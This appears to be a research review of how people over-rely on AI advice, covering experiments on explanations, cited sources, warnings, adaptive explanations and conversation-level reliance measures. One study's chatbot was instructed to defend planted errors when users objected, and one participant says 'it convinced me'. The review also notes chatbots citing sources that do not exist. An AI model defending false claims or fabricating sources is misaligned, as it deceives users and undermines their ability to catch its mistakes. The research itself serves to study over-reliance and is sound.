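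According to a rival account, explanations persuade people whatever their quality. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work in which explanations with no useful content could still raise trust. And when an explanation conflicts with what people expected, they may find it easier to explain the conflict away than to reject the advice.

To choose between these accounts, we need to know how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If explanations exposed bad reasoning, the gap between these two rates would widen. Suppose instead that explanations raise the first rate from 70% to 80% and the second from 50% to 60%. People rely on the AI more, but the gap is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy still rises if the AI is usually right. With two possible answers and an AI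 that is right in 75 of 100 cases, they gain 7.5 right answers and lose 2.5.

### More reliance without better discrimination

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed each price from photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's advice was right for 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

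| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People followed right advice significantly more often when they saw explanations (*p* = .007). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = .52). The effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. So people relied on the advice more, with no clear change in how well they told right advice from wrong. Highlighted words had a similar effect in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

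Mishra and colleagues nevertheless report that explanations improved appropriate reliance, because they define it as the share of final decisions that are right. That share rose by 2.1 percentage points in one pair of groups and 3.8 in the other. Even the best group got 66.9% right, but would have got 75% right by always following the AI. These participants were poor at spotting the AI's errors, so almost anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their score.

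Unlike the first pair of groups, the second pair also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Seeing these two assessments conflict made no difference, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to make people suspicious. Seeing them agree made people more trusting. When the assessments agreed, displaying them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistake.

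Across all the cars, this display made people follow right advice about 5 percentage points more often and override wrong advice about 6 points less often. This improves decisions overall when the AI is right three times in four, but it would make them worse if people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time.

### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people do better than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which people can understand without knowing whether the answer is right.

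Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also take a long time to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

A film review is different. Suppose an AI says a review is positive and highlights phrases praising the special effects and the engaging theme. The highlights look convincing, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Highlighted text can work well for other questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence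 from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, they can check the answer by reading that sentence alone.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations rarely expose errors. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It may also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to solve the problem herself. They think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. A path drawn by a separate program would be just as easy to check.

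They tested the argument against 29 published results.

| | Results | People with AI beat both people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation lets people verify the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation does not | 24 | 3 |

The three exceptions, two of them from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, are weak evidence against the theory. In those studies, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as when they also saw an explanation, so the explanations may not have helped.

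The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some cases could have gone either way. For example, they classify a study of written arguments about long documents as not allowing verification, but a study in which people could question a model about long texts as allowing it. The first study found no complementary performance and the second did. A stricter test would classify the explanations in advance.

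Explanations can also make some answers easier to check than others. If the AI draws a path that crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the AI says there is no path, it has nothing to draw. Similarly, when the radiologist's software marks a spot, she can examine it herself, but when it calls a scan clear, she has no particular place to look. Highlighting could therefore help her avoid needless follow-ups while doing little about missed tumours, which are the more harmful error.

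For many decisions, people can't verify the AI's advice at the time. For example, no explanation can show a judge whether a defendant will be re-arrested next year, because that also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with sources that people could check. They gave 308 participants eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Its replies included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers had prepared the replies in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

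| Reply contained | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

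Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When replies had an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. People evidently could not tell a good justification from a bad one on these questions, as the persuasion account predicts.

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, a significant difference between the two effects (*p* = .002). But people opened at least one source in only about 28% of the replies that had sources and no explanation. If the fall in agreement with wrong answers came entirely from those cases, the sources would have changed people's answers in about a third of them. Any benefit in the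 other replies would have to come from people noticing something about the links without opening them.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%. People also opened the sources slightly less often when they had an explanation. A company that wants users to catch its chatbot's mistakes might therefore do better to show a short answer with good sources than to add an explanation.

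The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. But chatbots have cited sources that do not exist or do not support the answer. Links like those could make a wrong answer look well researched to anyone who doesn't open them.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which gave people another way to catch errors. In the question about Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation.

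This fits the verifiability argument, because a reader can check a contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. But Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we also don't know whether contradictions would have led people to reject right answers. If they would, contradictions help only if they are more common in explanations for wrong answers.

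### Asking the AI to explain itself

People might learn more from an explanation if they could ask questions about it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; "XAI" means explainable AI) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave an answer, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

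The control group saw only the prediction. Other participants could explore five kinds of explanation, such as which facts mattered most or what change in the application would reverse the prediction. They used a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or an agent built on the language model GPT-4 that took typed questions.

| | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model agent |
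|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

All the explanations made people switch to the AI's answer much more often. RSR fell sharply, meaning that people more often gave up their own correct answers, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. RSR was lowest among people who used the agent, significantly lower than with the dashboard but not significantly lower than with the scripted chat. Agent users also had the poorest understanding of which facts most influenced the AI's answers, although they spent almost three times as long on the study as the control group.

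He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Getting fluent answers to their own questions could well give people that feeling. A simpler reason may be that the explanations described the model's reasoning, and participants could not learn from discussing it whether a particular applicant would repay. Another version of the scripted chat, which compared the participant's reasons with the AI's, did no better, with an RSR of 0.26.

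The size of the effect is uncertain. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each participant had at most three cases that counted toward RSR, and some probably had none. The control group's averages also look inconsistent. Every switch is to either right or wrong advice, so the group's switch fraction should lie between its RAIR of 0.35 and the 0.43 implied by its RSR, but it is 0.31. Averaging each score over different participants could cause this, as could counting people with no relevant cases as zero. The researchers also added the language-model agent after registering their plan for the other groups. The evidence that explanations increased reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that a language model made the problem worse.

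### Making people stop and think

If people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it, prompting them to think might help. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowing the term cognitive forcing for features that interrupt a quick, automatic response. A designer can make people record their own answer before they see the AI's, make them wait for the advice, or show it only when they ask for it. They found that these features reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations. However, the features require more effort and slow decisions down, and people may like the system less.

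Asking people to answer before they see the advice does not always work. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered first agreed with wrong advice more often. An interruption gives people time to reconsider but no new information about the case.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered a different, cost-benefit account of why people ignore explanations. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they expect to gain from checking. People may therefore accept an answer without checking it even when they are able to think critically about it.

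Suppose a participant in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze task loses 10 cents for a wrong answer, and the AI is wrong one time in five. A check that always finds the error is worth 2 cents to her on average. If she values her time at 1 cent for every ten seconds, she should spend up to 20 seconds on the check.

| What she would have to do | Time | Cost to her | Worth doing for 2 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
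| Solve the maze herself | 60 seconds | 6 cents | No |
| Trace a highlighted path | 10 seconds | 1 cent | Yes |
| Follow a long written explanation | 40 seconds | 4 cents | No |

Here she checks the AI's answers when she gets the highlighted path but not when she gets the written explanation, even if both would reveal the error. If the penalty rose to 50 cents, a check would be worth 10 cents and she would be willing to do any of the three checks. If she could solve the maze in five seconds, she wouldn't need an explanation. Explanations should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

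This account fits well with the verifiability argument and suggests when a forced pause might help. If the radiologist has to wait ten seconds before she can sign, she can use that time to look again at a marked spot without spending extra time. A pause should help much less for a loan officer who has already read the application and has nothing further to check.

### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

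*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from a language model. Its 400 participants, recruited online, answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and answered again. For the law questions, the researchers showed right and wrong advice equally often.

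One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. A second group saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A third group saw the reasoning without the answer, which they had to work out themselves. A control group saw the ordinary advice.

The results for the law questions look like this. Switching from one wrong answer to another counts here as accepting wrong advice.

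| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three methods made people accept wrong advice less often. Leaving out the answer and highlighting also seemed to make them accept right advice less often, though not to a statistically significant degree. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, which compares the two rates of switching (*p* = .04).

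The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to check the argument, which they could do with a logic question. But the result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested the ratio for three methods, once on the law questions and at three different thresholds on the jars. That makes twelve tests, so one result at *p* = .04 is weak evidence. People who see the same warning every day may also learn to ignore it.

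In the jar task, none of the methods significantly improved the ratio. Leaving out the final calculation had the largest effect. If we count any movement towards the advice as reliance, it reduced reliance on harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67%. It therefore mostly made people rely less on advice overall. Some people probably decided that the advice wasn't worth doing the arithmetic for, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

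The highlighting may have failed because it measured uncertainty about word choice rather than about facts. A model can spread probability across several wordings of a correct fact, or give high probability to every word of a false sentence. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group rated the ordinary advice.

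Spending more time on the advice did not reliably lead to better decisions. People took longest when the answer was left out, and those who saw the disclaimer took hardly any longer than the control group. Across all the groups, people's confidence in their answers to the law questions rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (*p* = .02). Self-reported confidence would therefore have been a poor measure of whether any of these methods had worked.

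### Adapting the help to the user's trust

The methods described so far treat every user and every moment alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the help according to how much the user trusted the AI at the time. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

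These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed people a short explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5. When their trust was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The comparison group always saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, with no explanation, so any benefit was beyond that of showing the confidence alone.

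They scored the results by adding the share of wrong advice people accepted to the share of right advice they rejected, counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They call this sum "total inappropriate reliance." When there are two possible answers, it falls only if the rate of switching to right advice rises relative to the rate of switching to wrong advice. It therefore measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, not just how much they rely on the AI.

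| | Supporting explanations when trust was low | Counter-explanations when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in total inappropriate reliance | 9% to 38% | 19% to 36% |
| Rise in final accuracy | 10% to 19% | 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover three experiments, one with doctors and two with laypeople. Srinivasan and Thomason summarize them as up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy. Those are the best results from two methods, and they include only decisions where trust was low or high and the person had initially disagreed with the AI. If one decision in ten were like this, a 20-point gain in accuracy on those decisions would raise overall accuracy by only 2 points.

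The same explanations were less useful when people saw them on every problem, and supporting explanations shown this way lowered the doctors' accuracy. This suggests that timing mattered as well as content. However, participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of its benefit may have come from the delay.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays separately with laypeople. Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking had little effect. These results give some support to cognitive forcing, although the task used science questions, which people could reason about during the pause.

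Another experiment tested the method with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, the adaptive explanations cut total inappropriate reliance from 83.5% to 68.2% and raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. The gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 points. These are among the clearest gains in this literature in telling right advice from wrong, but the groups were small. The experiment also randomized people, not the moments being compared. If an explanation restored someone's trust, that person no longer counted among the low-trust cases, so the two sets of cases may have differed in more than the help people received.

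Outside an experiment, a user's trust in an AI would rarely be measured, and few people would want to rate it after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best method's estimates correlated only .51 with people's ratings, and no method detected very low or very high trust well. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas a doctor or a tenant asking a chatbot for advice usually does not.

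High trust can be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason used AIs that were right 64% or 71% of the time, so people who rated their trust at 9 or 10 were probably too trusting. But with an AI that is almost always right, counter-explanations could easily leave people with fewer right answers overall.

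## How do measures of whole conversations build on single-decision scores?

RAIR scores how often people take right advice, and RSR scores how often they keep their own right answers. Researchers designed both for experiments made up of separate questions. To calculate them, a researcher needs an initial answer that the person gave without the AI, one identifiable piece of advice, a known right answer, and decisions that do not affect each other. All of these can be available when a radiologist reads 100 scans, first alone and then with the AI's advice, but there may be none when a tenant asks a chatbot how to leave her flat.

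A person talking with a chatbot may have no initial answer, because she is asking to form one. Even if she has one, her views after the first reply may come partly from the chatbot. A researcher could ask her to write down her opinion before every turn, but that would turn the conversation into a test.

The advice is also hard to isolate. A single reply might contain a notice period, a suggestion to phone the landlord and a draft letter, and the tenant can use one and ignore the others. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score someone who accepts a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, or the reverse. They add that a model can influence how a person frames a problem without recommending anything.

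Some of the tenant's questions have a right answer, such as how much notice she must give, but others, such as whether she should move at all, may not. Her decisions also affect each other. A radiologist who misreads one scan does not change the next one, but if the tenant accepts a wrong claim, her next question may assume it is true.

### One false premise

Suppose the conversation begins in February, and the tenant already knows that her contract runs until the end of June. Where she lives, tenants on a monthly contract can leave with one month's notice, but those on a fixed contract owe rent until the contract ends.

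| Turn | Her view before the reply | Chatbot's reply | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She should give notice in writing | Give notice in writing | Agrees |
| 2 | Her contract runs until June | It has become a monthly contract (wrong) | Accepts this |
| 3 | One month's notice is enough | One month's notice is enough | Agrees |
| 4 | She owes no rent after March | She owes no rent after March | Agrees |
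| 5 | Her letter should give 31 March as the end date | Drafts a letter with that date | Sends it |

RSR counts only turn 2, where she gave up a right answer for a wrong one. RAIR and RSR both leave out turns 3 to 5 because she and the chatbot start those turns with the same wrong answer. The scores therefore include only one mistake, even though the whole task failed and she owes three more months of rent. If she had resisted wrong advice on nine minor points elsewhere, her RSR would be 0.90, but she would still owe the extra rent.

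The traditional count of over-reliance, which ignores the initial answer, gives four cases of accepting wrong advice, but these are the same mistake counted four times. The count also depends on how the researcher grades the replies. The reply at turn 3 is wrong for this tenant but right for anyone who really has a monthly contract, so a researcher who checked each reply against the tenant's question might find only one error.

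### How errors add up

A person who resists most wrong advice can still fail a long task. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of catching each of an AI's errors, independently of the others. Her chance of catching three in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

| Errors in the task | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 95% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
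| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that missing any one of them ruins the task. The tenant's errors all follow from one premise, so she has several chances to notice the same mistake. If she has a 90% chance of catching it at turn 2 and, failing that, a 20% chance at each of the next three turns, she will miss it altogether about 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.8³). But her later chances may be close to zero if each reply makes the premise seem more settled. To work out how often people will complete a task, we need to know both their RSR and how the errors are connected.

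### Grading the conversation by its result

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) dropped the initial answer and graded each conversation as a whole because, they argue, a student who is still learning often has no initial answer to give. They studied 315 conversations that 182 students at a US university had with ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in autumn 2023. Each conversation was about one quiz problem, and the quizzes covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health.

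The researchers gave each conversation four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. They counted every incorrect ChatGPT answer as not addressing the question, so 12 combinations were possible instead of 16. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, and the language model GPT-4o supplied the other three labels.

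The tenant's conversation would get a single label, for following wrong advice to a wrong result. That describes her failure better than one mistake or four. The students' conversations divide up like this:

| ChatGPT's advice | Right final answers when students followed it | Right final answers when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
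| Wrong | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

The largest category in Zheng and colleagues' data, with 66 conversations, was failed application, in which students followed correct and relevant advice but still got the problem wrong. RAIR doesn't measure this kind of failure, because in a single-decision experiment anyone who adopts the correct answer is scored as correct.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. Students ignored good advice and then failed in 46 conversations, but followed wrong or irrelevant advice and then answered wrongly in only 14. However, ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to be misled. They followed 54% of the wrong advice and 62% of the correct and relevant advice, which suggests they were not good at telling the two apart.

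The table also gives a reason to doubt the labels. Students who followed wrong advice got the right answer slightly more often than those who followed correct advice. With only 30 such conversations, this could be luck, but some labels are probably wrong. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on just over 85% of the only about 25 conversations used to check it.

Whether a student followed the advice seems especially hard to judge. In the published example of failed application, a student asks for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and ChatGPT gives it correctly. The student then divides by 20 instead of 293, apparently because he used the temperature in degrees Celsius instead of kelvin. By definition, a failed application means that the student followed the advice, but according to the explanation printed with the example, he did not.

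Zheng and colleagues also put each student's labels in order to see how reliance developed. They report that negative patterns often persisted. For example, three students had two failed applications and no other conversations. But about a fifth of all conversations were failed applications, so chance would produce two to four such students among the 95 who had more than one conversation. The other 87 students used ChatGPT for only one problem, and a third of them got it right. Students who used it for more than one got the problem right in 46% of their conversations. That fits the researchers' suggestion that a bad start discouraged people, though weaker students may also have run out of time.

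### Watching what people do along the way

A single label for a whole conversation can't show where the conversation went wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* recorded what 77 people did while working with a chatbot. Participants ranked items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

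As in single-decision experiments, the researchers had the advantage of knowing which advice was wrong. They planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and instructed it to defend the errors if anyone objected. On these two tasks, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. On the ranking task, the score was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

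To link these scores to behaviour, the researchers logged every click, scroll, copy and paste, then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. Software grouped similar windows. Of the 154 groups, the researchers kept 54 whose average over-reliance score held for data they had set aside. Eighteen of these had clearly high or low scores.

In the trip-planning task, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Low scorers, unlike high scorers, also spent time reading the task before they turned to the chatbot. In the ranking task, low scorers tended to read the chatbot's reply once and then rank the items themselves, while high scorers went back to it for each item.

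Another pattern, closer to the tenant's problem, appeared in nine people in the ranking task, who paused, then wrote and rewrote follow-up questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed that something might be wrong, but their over-reliance scores were still high. One participant said he had discussed his disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". If the tenant asks the chatbot whether it is sure about her contract, she is checking the claim with the same source that made the error, so a researcher who counted follow-up questions as a sign of care would misjudge her.

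The weakest assumption is that one score describes the whole task. Every window gets the participant's final score, so if someone pastes carelessly for five minutes and then checks carefully for ten, the careful minutes also count as the behaviour of an over-reliant person. The method can associate a habit with bad results, but it can't identify when someone accepted an error.

Part of the link with copying also comes from how the score is defined. The errors were in the chatbot's text, so people who pasted more of it would tend to keep more errors. Someone who used none of that text would get a perfect score in the summary and travel tasks, no matter how much good advice she rejected.

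### Estimating the work a person would have done alone

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, replaced the missing initial answer with a simulated one. They ask how many steps the task would have taken without AI. If the person took *n* steps with the AI and would have needed *m* without it, then

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose a programmer completes a job in 150 steps and uses AI in 17 of them. A language model estimates that each of those 17 would have taken eight steps by hand. Without AI the job would have taken 133 + 136 = 269 steps, so the score is (269 − 150)/269, or 0.44. If every step takes equal effort, she has handed over about 44% of the work.

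The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier studies had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so the one-hour group should score higher if the measure is valid.

| | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | .018 |
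| Share of code taken from the AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | .072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | .881 |

The offloading score passed this test. The programmers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often (25.6% of their labelled interactions with it, against 11.9%). Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than the older measures. It may be, but *p*-values of .018 and .072 in the same 40 people are weak evidence of that.

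The score depends heavily on the estimate of *m*. In the example above, if each AI step had replaced four manual steps instead of eight, the score would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.25, a larger drop than the difference between the two groups. The groups used AI in almost the same number of steps, 17 and 18 on average, so most of the difference between their scores seems to come from the model's estimate of how many manual steps each AI step saved. That works out to about eight in the first group and five in the second.

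Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps as plausible, and the scores stayed much the same when the steps were generated by a different model. But the simulation describes an average user, so an expert who could fix a bug in two steps gets the same *m* as a beginner who would need twenty. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that some mental effort leaves no visible step.

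The offloading score measures how much the tenant relied on the chatbot, but it can't show whether she should have, because she would get the same score whether the chatbot was right or wrong about her contract. To judge whether reliance is appropriate, the researchers pair the score with an outcome. They asked each programmer ten questions about how the finished application worked, and proposed calling reliance excessive when it leads to poor understanding.

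Across all 40 programmers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was only −.145, which could easily be chance. It rose to −.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of people with high offloading scores and good understanding, but leaving out the people who fit a trend worst will always make it look stronger. Five of the 11 people left out had used the AI for features they did not know how to build, so they may have handed over a lot of work and learned from the result.

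### Accuracy before and after bad advice

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, keeps the initial answer and the known right answer, and measures how much of a person's performance remains when the AI fails. The simpler form of the measure uses only cases where the advice is wrong, and compares the share of right answers before and after people see the advice.

In the 200-decision example, the AI was wrong in 40 cases, and both groups had started with the right answer in 20 of them.

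| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice | 50% | 50% |
| Right after wrong advice | 20% | 37.5% |
| Change | −30 points | −12.5 points |

These figures add little to the older scores. If nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's, accuracy after wrong advice equals accuracy before it multiplied by RSR (0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 for group A). This nearly holds in a study of art judgements that Liu re-analysed. People were right 51.2% of the time before wrong advice and had an average RSR of 0.666, which gives a predicted accuracy of 34.1%. Their actual accuracy afterwards was 34.0%. Liu's version has the advantage of showing how well people could do the task before advice. He calls each such case a "decision-episode", but it is still a single decision.

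The other form tracks accuracy over time. It divides people's accuracy after the AI gets worse by their accuracy before, and averages this ratio over the period studied. Liu applied it to an experiment with 30 chess decisions. For some participants, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. These participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. They therefore kept 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, an average of 38.5%. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the AI.

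This shows people adapting, which RAIR and RSR would miss because they pool all the decisions. But the result depends on the baseline. The average is 38.5% when the baseline is the ten decisions before the change, and 44.3% when it is the first 20 decisions. Someone who ignored the AI throughout would also keep about 100% of her performance, even if she played badly. Liu therefore recommends also reporting how much people gain when the advice is right. In the art study, people who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right (correlation of −.419).

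Liu tested the framework on five published data sets with 1,074 participants in total. He had looked at these data while developing the method, so they are a weaker test of it than new experiments would be. Only the chess study followed a change in the AI over time, and even there each move was scored separately. None of the five studies tested what happens when a person accepts an error and bases the next question on it.

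### What people learn from the AI's record

Decisions also affect each other because people learn from experience. A tenant who discovers that the chatbot was wrong about her contract may trust it less next time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this in *The Belief Update Gate* by re-analysing their earlier experiment with 240 people. Each person saw 30 AI answers to questions about grammar, travel or images. For each one, they chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

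The researchers compared these estimates with a simple rule for learning from evidence:

new estimate = (*S* × starting estimate + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

Here *S* is the number of past cases the person's starting estimate is worth. Someone who starts at 70% with *S* = 10 should move to 64% after one failure, or to 73% after one success.

On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as they should under the rule, but 67.3% of the estimates did not move at all. Those that did moved about 95% as far as they should. Excluding the unchanged estimates was bound to raise this figure, and Biswas and colleagues present it only as a description. Still, it suggests that the average reflects a mix of many unchanged estimates and fewer that moved about the right distance, rather than slow learning.

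A person who leaves an estimate unchanged may still have learned something. If she thinks in round numbers, she has no reason to move a slider from 70 to 73. Consistent with this, people were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. But some people do seem to have failed to learn. Those who never changed an estimate were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the beginning and the end of a task, while the average error for the others fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

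The study measured what people reported about the AI, so it is much weaker evidence of how past outcomes change later reliance. People changed their estimates about as often when they had used the AI's answer (30%) as when they had not (33%), but the researchers did not model whether a changed estimate led to a different choice later. Participants also learned every time whether the AI had been right, which rarely happens in a conversation with a chatbot.

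### The gaps that remain

In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues match the features of language models that make measurement difficult with data researchers could collect.

| Problem | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| No separate decision points | How much the user adopts over a session; how much each turn influences her |
| Replies that are partly right | Which parts she accepts; how much she edits the text |
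| Success means different things in different tasks | Whether she completes the task, including follow-up later |
| No right answer | Whether she reaches her own goals; her well-being |
| Fluent text that hides errors | How often she relies on right and wrong replies; whether she checks them |

These are proposals, and some have obvious weaknesses. If the tenant changes "31 March" to "30 June" in a 200-word letter, she has corrected the mistake that matters, but a measure of how much she edited would show that she adopted nearly all of the chatbot's text.

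Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome where the AI's output can't be marked right or wrong. Relying on the model would be appropriate if the person reached the desired outcome, and over-reliance if they didn't. This makes it possible to score conversations about careers or relationships. But it would class the student with the entropy formula as over-reliant, although ChatGPT's formula was correct and he applied it incorrectly. It also brings back the problem of luck, since a bad outcome can follow good advice.

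An outcome also can't be measured until it happens, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest waiting days or weeks when someone asks for advice or help with a plan. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments measure accuracy, reliance and trust calibration within one session, immediately after people have used the AI. On the day she sent her letter, the tenant would probably have reported that the chatbot had helped her reach her goal, and she would have learned that it hadn't only when the landlord asked for April's rent.
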